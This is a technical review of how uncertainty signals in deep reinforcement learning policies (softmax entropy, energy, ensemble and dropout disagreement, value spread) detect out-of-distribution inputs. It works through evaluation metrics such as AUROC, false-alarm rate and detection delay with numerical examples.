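# Uncertainty signals in deep reinforcement learning policies and how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs

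## Trained policies, distribution shift and how a warning signal is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number after each one (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Once training ends, engineers usually freeze the network and use it in a game, a simulator or a robot. The frozen network outputs an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and the action itself doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar.

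An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the process that produced it differs from the one that produced the training data. An OOD detector computes a number, called the signal, at every step and raises an alarm when that number gets too high. Candidate signals include the spread of the network's action probabilities, the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task, the amount of future reward a network predicts, an estimate of how common the input was in training, and the error of a learned model that predicts the next step.

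### A policy in a small maze

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a small game that illustrates all the basic terms. An agent starts at one end of a T-shaped maze, where a signal shows either green or purple. The far end has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next, which in this maze is the agent's location and the colour it started with. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. Here it receives its location at every step but the colour only at the start. An episode is one run from start to goal. The policy is the trained function that maps an observation, plus whatever the agent remembers, to an action or to probabilities over actions. A value estimate, or Q-value, predicts the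 total future reward after a given action in a given state. If the agent is four moves from the correct goal and heading straight for it, the correct value is 1 minus three penalties of 0.1, or 0.7. If it is heading for the wrong goal from the same distance, the correct value is −1.3. Most algorithms also discount later rewards a little, which these figures leave out. Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate these values.

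When the actions form a short list, the policy network usually computes one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of action k is exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f) over all the actions, where f_k is the score of action k. The list has no entry for "none of these", and the probabilities are positive and add up to 1 on any input, including random noise. Training shapes the scores on training inputs, but on other inputs they are whatever the weights produce.

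Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for classifiers, which end in the same softmax step: in almost every direction, the top probability tends to 100% far from the data. A network built from ReLU units (each passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one) divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually stays in one region, where the scores grow at different rates and the gaps between them widen without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps. With two actions, a gap of 1 gives the leading action a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%.

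The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover camera images, whose pixel values stay in a fixed range. It also does not cover all network designs. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding an extra class gives ReLU networks a similar guarantee, but a standard policy network has neither radial basis units nor the extra class.

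### Where conditions can change

Conditions can differ from those in training in several ways. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split each step of interaction into components, each generated by its own rule, and call a change in one of these rules a distributional shift. They implemented each change separately in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, in which the agent observes a small window centred on itself.

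| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Transition dynamics (how a state and an action lead to the next state) | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards for a move, an obstacle and the target | −0.0001, −10, +10 | −0.1, −1, +1 |
| Observations | The window shows its surroundings in place | The window's contents wrap round by one cell along both axes |

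They list the policy's implementation as a fifth component. Rounding a network's outputs to save computation can change its actions even if the environment stays the same.

Because a shift is defined as a change in the rules, changing data alone do not make one. If the obstacles had moved in a fixed pattern throughout training, every observation would differ from the last, but there would be no shift. Rules can also change without affecting how often each first observation occurs. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. After the shift, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The camera initially shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the observations give no hint of the two changes until the agent moves.

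A change in rewards is even harder to detect, since a frozen policy normally receives no reward. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) changed only the rewards in recorded episodes, and their detectors' scores stayed byte-for-byte identical. A control detector that took rewards as input did detect the change. The signals listed at the start therefore cannot detect a reward shift, because they don't use rewards.

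The kinds of shift also differ in what they cost. Wibowo and colleagues collected results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark of disturbances, for a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the observations cut the policy's total reward by 84%. Noise of the same size in the actions cut it by 34%. (Equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances.)

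### How a policy's actions shape its later inputs

A policy's action affects its next observation, whereas an image classifier's answer does not affect the next picture it receives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives this as the reason why detectors for policies need separate tests. One of its faults, in LunarLander, a game of landing a small craft with three engines, makes the craft intermittently repeat an earlier engine command in place of the current one. After one wrong firing, the craft tilts slightly more than it should. The next observation shows this tilt correctly and the policy responds to it, but the engine may again do something else. Each step differs only slightly from the last, but the craft can end up in positions that never occurred in training.

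The standard explanation of this drift comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small error leads the policy to a state the expert rarely visited. Because there is little training data for that state, the policy is less accurate there and its next error is larger. The usual remedy, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right actions in the states the policy reached, and retrain it with those examples added to the data.

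A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so its training includes some of its early mistakes. But Suau and colleagues point out that the range of states it visits narrows once it settles on one way of doing the task. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes between states a policy visits, states it could reach but does not, and states that cannot occur in the training environment. In one of its examples, a small change to the starting state cut an agent's reward by an order of magnitude.

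### Uncertainty from lack of data and uncertainty from chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and could be reduced by more training, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent has. If a patch of floor in the maze sends the agent sideways half the time, the agent's uncertainty about the next crossing is aleatoric, and it will remain even after ten thousand crossings. The agent's uncertainty about a corridor it has never entered is epistemic, even if everything in the corridor is regular.

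Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would be inadequate for OOD detection, though it seems the more natural of the two kinds of uncertainty to measure. For the image and text classifiers they consider, uncertainty about the network's weights shrinks to nothing as training data grow without limit. Many inputs would still be OOD at that point, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD. When they fitted a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks with an approximate distribution over its last-layer weights, detection got worse as they added training data. The same logic applies to policies, but how much it matters for agents trained on narrow experience is an empirical question.

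### Unfamiliar input, uncertain choice, coming failure

Studies of warning signals often don't distinguish between whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the choice of action is uncertain, and whether the policy is about to fail. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define OOD detection as finding inputs on which the model is uncertain. They alter the physics or the images of three games, keep the altered versions in which the trained agent fails, and test their detectors on those. A detector can score well on this test by tracking any of the three, and the test cannot show whether the detector would also raise an alarm in an altered game that the agent still plays well.

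The answers differ in the maze. Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze, where the quickest routes to the green and purple goals run through different cells. An agent that always takes the quickest route can forget the colour, because its location already reveals it. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route onto the other. Performance collapsed because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Yet during training, the agents had constantly visited the cells they reached after slipping. A policy that relies only on location assigns the same action probabilities there as on its successful runs, so those probabilities would give no warning, and neither would an estimate of how common the location was. A detector that compares each move with its expected result could register the slip, but only at the step when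 it happens.

Agents can also succeed in unfamiliar states. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) kept the environment the same but started each agent from the middle of a successful run by another, separately trained agent. Plots of the visited states showed almost no overlap between agents, so the starting points were unfamiliar. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, agents trained with the common algorithm PPO failed 81.6% of the time from these states, compared with 3.9% when they continued from their own. On Ant, which has four legs and seldom falls, the corresponding rates were 3.5% and 1.0%. An alarm on every unfamiliar state would have been useful on Humanoid, but on Ant most of the alarms would have come before successful runs.

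Value estimates in the same study were lower on unfamiliar states, and lower still on those from which the agent went on to fail. For Humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, the average estimate was about 590 on an agent's own states, 305 on unfamiliar states from which it went on to succeed, and 103 on those from which it failed. The estimates for the two unfamiliar groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 182 and 136 respectively.

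An uncertain choice can also be harmless. If two routes to a goal are equally short, a good policy may split its probability evenly between them, even though the input is familiar and there is no risk of failing. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, which were unsure how to label photographs that showed several objects. These photographs came from the training distribution, but uncertainty scores separated them from OOD ones only slightly better than chance.

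### Thresholds, AUROC and delay

An uncertainty signal can serve as an alarm once a threshold is set. In CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro set a threshold on the spread of value estimates across an ensemble of networks trained for the same task. The spread stayed below the threshold for nearly the whole episode with the normal pole, but was above it from the first steps with a pole four times as long. Most signals separate normal and OOD cases less cleanly, so lowering the threshold catches more OOD cases but also flags more normal ones.

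AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose three normal steps score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD steps score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.4 is higher than two of the normal scores, while 0.7 and 0.9 are each higher than all three. The OOD score is therefore higher in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to fall when it should rise. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 0.9 to 900 would not affect it. Many signals drift during an episode even when no fault is present, so the normal scores should also come from comparable moments. Mittag and colleagues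 therefore take them from a clean run at the same timestep.

A detector in use has a single threshold, so many studies also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD cases and count the share of normal cases that it flags. In the example, catching 95% of three OOD cases means catching all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.4. One in three normal scores exceeds that, which gives a false-alarm rate of 33% even though the signal's AUROC looked respectable. A signal no better than chance would score about 95%. Some papers, including one by Li and colleagues, instead set the threshold to accept 95% of normal cases and report the share of OOD cases that are missed.

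Neither number measures how soon the alarm goes off. Detection delay counts the steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm, and an episode with no alarm counts as the longest possible delay. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM, which measures the error of an ensemble of learned transition models, had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334. It ranked cases well, but Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and faulty steps seldom scored that high. In the later study, the same team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The games and faults were partly different, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.

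The lower threshold is designed to flag about 5% of normal steps, and Mittag and colleagues measured 4.9% for nearly all their detectors. An episode of LunarLander runs for up to 500 steps, so a full-length episode in which nothing goes wrong would produce 25 false alarms on average (500 × 0.05). Reducing this to one false alarm in twenty such episodes would require a rate of 1 in 10,000 steps. The team calibrated its thresholds on twenty clean episodes per policy, at most 10,000 steps in this game, so a threshold that strict would depend on the single highest calibration score.

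An alarm that fired at random on the same 5% of steps would go off, on average, about 20 steps after a fault began, so a short delay alone does not show that a detector works. Only five of the fifteen detectors in the later study had average delays below 20 steps. All fifteen ranked faulty steps above clean ones more often than not, so the longer delays of the other ten do not make them worse than chance. Average delays can be long because real false alarms tend to come in runs with long gaps between them, and because a few episodes without any alarm raise the average considerably.

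## Theory of signals read from action probabilities, value estimates and ensembles

The warning signals that need the least computation use numbers a policy already produces when choosing its action. Signals that need more computation come from running several networks, or one network several times, and measuring how much the outputs differ.

### Scores from one set of action probabilities

The scores f_k that softmax turns into action probabilities p_k are usually called logits. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses five confidence measures based on these numbers. The table gives their values for a policy with three actions, first with logits of 4, 1 and 0, then with every logit lowered by 4.

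| Signal | Formula | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 0, −3, −4 | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | max p_k | 0.936 | 0.936 | low |
| Margin | highest p_k minus second-highest | 0.890 | 0.890 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.274 | 0.274 | high |
| Maximum logit | max f_k | 4 | 0 | low |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_k) | −4.07 | −0.07 | high |

The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and log n when n actions share it equally, which is 0.693 for two actions and 1.386 for four.

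With two actions, the maximum probability, the margin and the entropy rank inputs in the same order, so their AUROCs are identical. With three or more actions, they can rank inputs differently. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a lower maximum than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which suggests more uncertainty, but they have a lower entropy (0.693 against 0.950), which suggests less.

The gaps between the logits are the same in both columns, so the three signals based on probabilities are the same too. Energy also depends on the logits' overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed that the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit (in the table, −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.936). Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so these differences partly cancel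 in the sum. In one example, an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles had a top probability of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, switching from maximum probability to energy cut the share of unfamiliar pictures missed from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

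It is less clear that energy should work for policies. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar pictures because it raises the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum in the energy formula. A policy has no correct label, and training typically raises the logit of an action that turned out better than expected and lowers the logit of one that turned out worse, so the argument applies only loosely.

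### Why entropy can be high on familiar inputs

Using entropy as a signal assumes that acting well mostly means acting non-randomly, as *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) states. If so, training should reduce the policy's entropy in the states it visits, and high entropy would indicate a state it has not visited. But training does not constrain the entropy in unvisited states. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's top probability can approach 100% far from the training data, which brings its entropy close to zero.

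The assumption also fails where several actions are equally good, because an even split between two of them has an entropy of 0.693, however familiar the state. Engineers often make such cases more common by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy during training for keeping its entropy up so that it continues to explore. Suppose the agent makes a single choice and training maximizes the expected value plus α times the entropy. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q_k/α), where Q_k is the action's value. With α = 1, the entropy is 0.582 in a state where the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, and 0.0005 where it is worth 10 more. Both states can be equally familiar, so the entropy measures how much the choice matters relative to the size of the bonus. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also trains the agent to seek out states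 in which its policy will have high entropy, as Sedlmeier and colleagues explain, so some of the agent's most familiar states may be high-entropy ones.

A deterministic policy outputs one action and no probabilities, so it has none of these signals. An agent that takes the action with the highest value estimate could pass its estimates through softmax, but the resulting probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards. Estimates of 1 and 2 become probabilities of 27% and 73%. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the estimates become 10 and 20 and the probabilities become 0.005% and 99.995%, although the best policy is the same.

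Robots usually need continuous actions, such as a torque for each joint. The agent often samples these actions from a Gaussian whose mean is the output of the policy network. The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is ½ log(2πeσ²), which does not depend on the mean. Many implementations of PPO learn a single σ for each joint and use it on every input. The entropy is then the same for every input, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

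### How ensemble members come to disagree

You cannot tell from a single set of action probabilities whether several actions are equally good or the policy lacks training data for that input. Ensembles are meant to measure the lack of data directly, through disagreement between their members. Training makes the members' outputs similar on the inputs it covers, while each network extrapolates on its own to other inputs. Disagreement is informative only if those extrapolations differ, and the main methods use different ways to make them differ.

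One method adapts the bootstrap from statistics. A statistician draws data points at random from a dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. On average this leaves out about 37% of the original points. Repeating the analysis on many such datasets shows how much each estimate depends on which data happened to come in. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied the idea to DQN, an algorithm that learns a value estimate for each action and normally takes the action with the highest one. Their version works as follows:

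1. Build a network whose early layers feed K separate output layers, called heads. Each head starts from its own random weights and produces its own value estimates.
2. In every episode, draw a 0 or a 1 for each head. Only heads that drew a 1 train on that episode.
3. Train each head towards targets computed from its own earlier estimates.
4. At the start of an episode, pick one head at random and follow its preferred actions until the end.

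Picking a head at random serves exploration. A detector uses only the spread of the heads' values.

If an action's reward is noisy and each head sees a random half of the agent's attempts at it, the heads' averages will be nearly the same after a thousand attempts but can be far apart after three. In Atari games, however, the share of data each head received made little difference to performance, so Osband and colleagues gave every head all of it. The heads then differed only because of their starting weights and separate targets. This was enough for their experiments, but they warned that it would not be enough in all situations. They also noted that sharing the early layers saves computation but makes the heads less diverse.

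Random starting weights may not be enough to make ensemble members disagree in unfamiliar states. In the extreme case where an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero for all states, including states it has never seen. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) therefore gives each member a second network, called a prior function, with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of its trainable network and its prior function, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Suppose the correct value in a visited state is 0 and two members' prior functions output 3 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn to output −3 and 2, so both members predict 0. In a new state the prior functions might output 1 and 4, and the members will disagree unless their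 trainable networks happen to cancel this difference too.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the data, gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution of beliefs that follows from a prior belief and the data). In a model with two input features, a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1, 99 observations of the input (1, 0) reduce the variance of the prediction for that input to 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. The variance for the input (0, 1) stays at 1 because the observations contain no information about the second weight. The proof does not extend to deep networks, since a trainable network may learn to cancel its prior function well beyond the training data.

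Designers can also train the members to disagree. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of critics on data from a normal simulator and from one with altered physics. On the normal data, each critic learns to match its target. On the altered data, the training loss includes an extra term, exp(−d²/2δ²), where d is the distance between the critic's estimate and its own target and δ is a constant. This penalty is largest when the estimate matches the target and shrinks as they separate. It pushes each critic away from its target rather than from the other critics, so it doesn't prevent them all from moving the same way. Designers must also choose in advance which physical properties to alter.

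### Disagreement from a single network with dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, which reduces the network's reliance on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The same input goes through the network T times with different units set to zero, and the spread of the T outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. The paper derived this procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, as an approximation to Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions.

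The variance of the outputs is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. If four passes give 4, 6, 5 and 9, the mean is 6, the mean square is 39.5 and the variance is 3.5. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for noise in the data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to a value network with ten passes but omits the constant, to isolate the epistemic part.

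Dropout needs only one network, but the spread it produces need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues proved in their paper on prior functions that duplicating every item in the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For example, suppose a network with one weight w should output 1, and its single unit is dropped half the time, so it outputs either w or 0. The average squared error is ½(1 − w)² + ½, which is smallest at w = 1. The output is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, with a variance of 0.25, however many times the target appears in the data. In larger networks the output depends on many units, and a later variant called concrete dropout learns the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly it does so.

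### Splitting entropy into indecision and disagreement

Several sets of action probabilities, whether from ensemble members or dropout passes, can be averaged into one policy. The entropy of the averaged policy is the sum of two parts:

entropy of the average = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information is the average over members of Σ_a p_i(a) log(p_i(a)/p̄(a)), where p_i(a) is the probability that member i gives to action a and p̄(a) is the average of p_i(a) over members. It is zero when all members have the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. In information theory, it measures how much knowing which member was picked at random reveals about the action.

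| Probabilities of the two members | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98) | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

In the top two rows the averaged policy is (0.5, 0.5), so its entropy is the same in both. But in the top row each member strongly prefers a different action, while in the middle row neither member has a preference. Mutual information is therefore higher in the top row. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, compute it across dropout passes to decide when a policy should wait for a separate planner. They note that the formula requires a probability for each action. If several deterministic policies choose from the same short list of actions, each can be treated as giving probability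 1 to its choice. Every member's entropy is then zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the votes, which is 0.500 nats for a four-to-one vote.

Researchers often call the mean member entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. These terms make sense for a classifier, whose training labels may be random. They fit a policy less well, because its probabilities describe the agent's behavior, not the environment's. A policy's entropy may come from an entropy bonus or from equally good actions, even in a deterministic environment.

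Mutual information can also be misleading. Suppose two separately trained policies reach a junction with two equally short routes, and one has learned to go left and the other right. Their probabilities could be those in the top row of the table, although both policies have passed the junction thousands of times and both choices are correct. More training would not remove this disagreement. Dropout passes through a single policy are less prone to this problem because they share the same learned preference.

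### Uncertain values and uncertain choices

Ensembles of value networks raise a similar question: should the signal be the spread of the values, or disagreement about which action is best? Suppose three members make these estimates:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Action B | 8 | 18 | 28 |

Each action's value has a standard deviation of 8.2 across the ensemble, but every member prefers A by exactly 2. The two values rise and fall together, so their difference has no spread. Members can also disagree about the best action when their values hardly vary. If they value A at 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, and B at 9.9, 10.1 and 9.8, the second member would choose B and the others would choose A. This disagreement matters little, because even if the second member is right, choosing A lowers the expected return by only 0.2.

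Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) studied this distinction in *Successor Uncertainties*. They looked at posterior sampling, an exploration method in which the agent draws one plausible set of values at the start of each episode and acts on it throughout, so its behaviour depends only on which actions come out best in each draw. They proved that, whenever there is some uncertainty about the values, another model exists that produces the same choices with different means or variances. A model therefore doesn't need the correct value variances to make the right choices. They also showed that having the correct variances is not enough. In one of their examples, the agent must choose "up" L times in a row to earn a reward. If its uncertainty about each value is symmetric, independent of the rest and centred on the same number for both actions, its chance of doing so is at most 1 in 2^L, or 1 in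 1,024 for ten steps, whatever the variances.

The important property of the estimates is their joint distribution, which describes how they vary together. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have identical predictions for a single toss but different joint predictions. For example, one coin may be fair and the other may have the same unknown face on both sides. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) showed that good performance requires accurate joint predictions in a broad class of decision problems.

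Which kind of uncertainty should trigger an alarm depends on what can be done in response. In the first example, there is no reason to call an expert who can only recommend A or B, because the members already agree on A. If an operator can also stop the robot, and stopping is worth 15, then stopping is best by the first member's estimates and A is best by the other two, so the same value estimates leave the choice uncertain. A large spread in value can therefore be worth reporting even if the members agree on the policy's best action, because the policy's actions usually don't include stopping or asking for help.

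### How uncertainty passes backwards through value learning

A state's value includes rewards that come much later, so uncertainty about a distant part of the environment should also affect the states that lead there. Most value-learning methods use the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the (usually discounted) value of what follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a similar equation for uncertainty:

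u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + expected u(s′, a′)

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state after action a in state s, and the expectation is over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The equation starts at the end of an episode and works backwards. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that its solution is never less than the posterior variance of the value, provided that rewards are bounded and that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. (Treating each state at each timestep as a separate state satisfies the second condition.)

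The equation adds variances because standard deviations do not add up the same way. Suppose a path has ten steps and the uncertainties about their rewards are independent, each with a variance of 0.1. The total reward then has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.16. Some older exploration methods do this, so they overestimate the uncertainty about long paths.

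The solution can still be too high if the environment or the policy is random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with a known probability of one half each, and the agent's beliefs about their values are independent, with the same mean and a variance of 4. The value of the action is the average of the two values, so its variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. The equation gives 4, the expected variance of the next state's value, because it ignores that independent errors partly cancel. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, corrected this by subtracting a term from the local uncertainty, which can make it negative (in this example, −2). Under similar assumptions, their equation gives the posterior variance exactly. In their small example, the exact variance was 15.7 and the tightest earlier bound was 21.3. Their equation also includes the discount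 factor, which is squared because variances are in squared units. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, uncertainty 100 steps ahead keeps 37% of its standard deviation but only 13% of its variance.

A high value spread doesn't necessarily mean that the current state is unfamiliar, because a well-known state may lead to unfamiliar ones. Uncertainty also passes back from later states to earlier ones only during training. If someone blocks a corridor after the network has been frozen, the value estimates at the corridor's entrance stay the same until the change is visible in the observations.

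### Shared and independent training targets

An ensemble can pass uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones without solving a separate equation, but only if each member trains on its own estimates. Each member adjusts its value for a state towards a target, which is the observed reward plus an estimate of the next state's value. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward or discounting, and three members value state 2 at 10, 20 and 30. If each uses its own estimate as the target, they learn 10, 20 and 30 for state 1 as well. If they share a target instead, they all learn the same value, which is 20 if they use the average and 10 if they use the minimum. Any disagreement that remains about state 1 then comes from differences in how the networks fit and generalize, not from their disagreement about state 2.

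Osband and colleagues found a related failure in methods that learn a mean and a variance for each value. Suppose the target has variance v, and training minimizes the expected squared difference between independent draws from the learned distribution and the target distribution. This quantity equals the squared difference of the means, plus v, plus the learned variance, so it is smallest when the learned variance is zero, however large v is.

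Besides hiding uncertainty, shared targets can turn a penalty for it into a bonus. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, designers often make value estimates cautious by subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) used the theory of infinitely wide networks to analyse what happens when all members train towards this cautious estimate. In such a network, an update at one data point also changes the estimates at others, and some of these effects can be negative. With independent targets, the effects are combined before the standard deviation is taken, so the penalty can't be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviations are taken first, so negative effects can make the penalty negative and raise the value estimate.

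For example, suppose two data points have independent deviations with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and they affect an estimate with weights of 1 and −0.5. Independent targets give a penalty of √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8. Shared targets give a penalty of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues checked their result in 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data. After excluding runs in which learning could diverge, they found 221 in which shared targets produced a bonus instead of a penalty.

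Shared targets are also common outside offline learning. Many algorithms for continuous actions train two critics and use the smaller of their estimates as the target for both. The gap between the two critics requires no extra training, but it is a poor substitute for the spread of an independently trained ensemble, because the shared target removes the uncertainty that should propagate back from later states.

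Algorithms that learn a whole distribution of returns estimate how much returns vary by chance. Even a well-trained ensemble does not measure this variation.

### Errors that the members share

Disagreement measures how far the members are from each other, whereas an operator wants to know how far they are from the truth. The bias-variance decomposition connects the two. Let y be the true value, q_1 to q_K the members' estimates and q̄ their average. Each error q_i − y can be written as (q_i − q̄) + (q̄ − y). After squaring and averaging over the members, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from an average sum to zero. This leaves:

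average squared error = (q̄ − y)² + average of (q_i − q̄)²

The last term is the ensemble's disagreement. It contains no information about the term before it, which is the squared error of the average.

Suppose a robot is about to fall and the true value of its next action is 0. If three ensemble members estimate 19, 20 and 21, their average squared error is 400.7, of which their disagreement accounts for only 0.7. Adding more members would make the estimate of that 0.7 more precise but would not reveal the other 400. If the true value were 20 and the members estimated 10, 20 and 30, disagreement would account for the entire average squared error of 66.7.

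Neither term in the decomposition can be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. If the members disagree widely, some of them must be wrong, but close agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all make the same error. This reasoning requires that the members estimate the same quantity. If each member predicts the returns of its own policy, the true values can differ, so the estimates can differ and still all be correct.

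Ensemble members can easily make the same mistake because they usually share an architecture, training data and reward. In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, for example, an ensemble of agents that all rely on location would agree on the wrong goal after a slip, with probabilities like those in the bottom row of the entropy table. Prior functions and different starting weights add diversity where the data do not determine the answer, but they cannot help where the data favour a rule that stops working when conditions change.

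### Inputs with identical features

An inner layer of a network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. Suppose a signal is a function g of these features alone. If a familiar input x and an unfamiliar input x′ have the same features, then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)), so the signal has the same value for both. This holds for every g, including the entropy of the action probabilities, the spread across heads that share the layer, the variance from dropout applied after it, and any density estimate fitted to the features. If each unfamiliar input in a test had the same features as a familiar counterpart, all these signals would have an AUROC of 0.5.

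Networks can easily map different inputs to identical features. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) gives 2 for both (3, 1) and (5, 3), and 0 for every input with x₂ > x₁. In practice, the features need only be close for the signals to be similar. If a signal changes by at most L per unit change in the features, two inputs whose features are 0.01 apart have signals that differ by at most 0.01 × L.

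Training for reward does not directly cause a network to preserve details that do not affect reward. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that this had happened to an agent in the game CoinRun, whose features did not seem to represent the coin it was supposed to collect. If the features lack the coin, no calculation on them can detect that it has moved.

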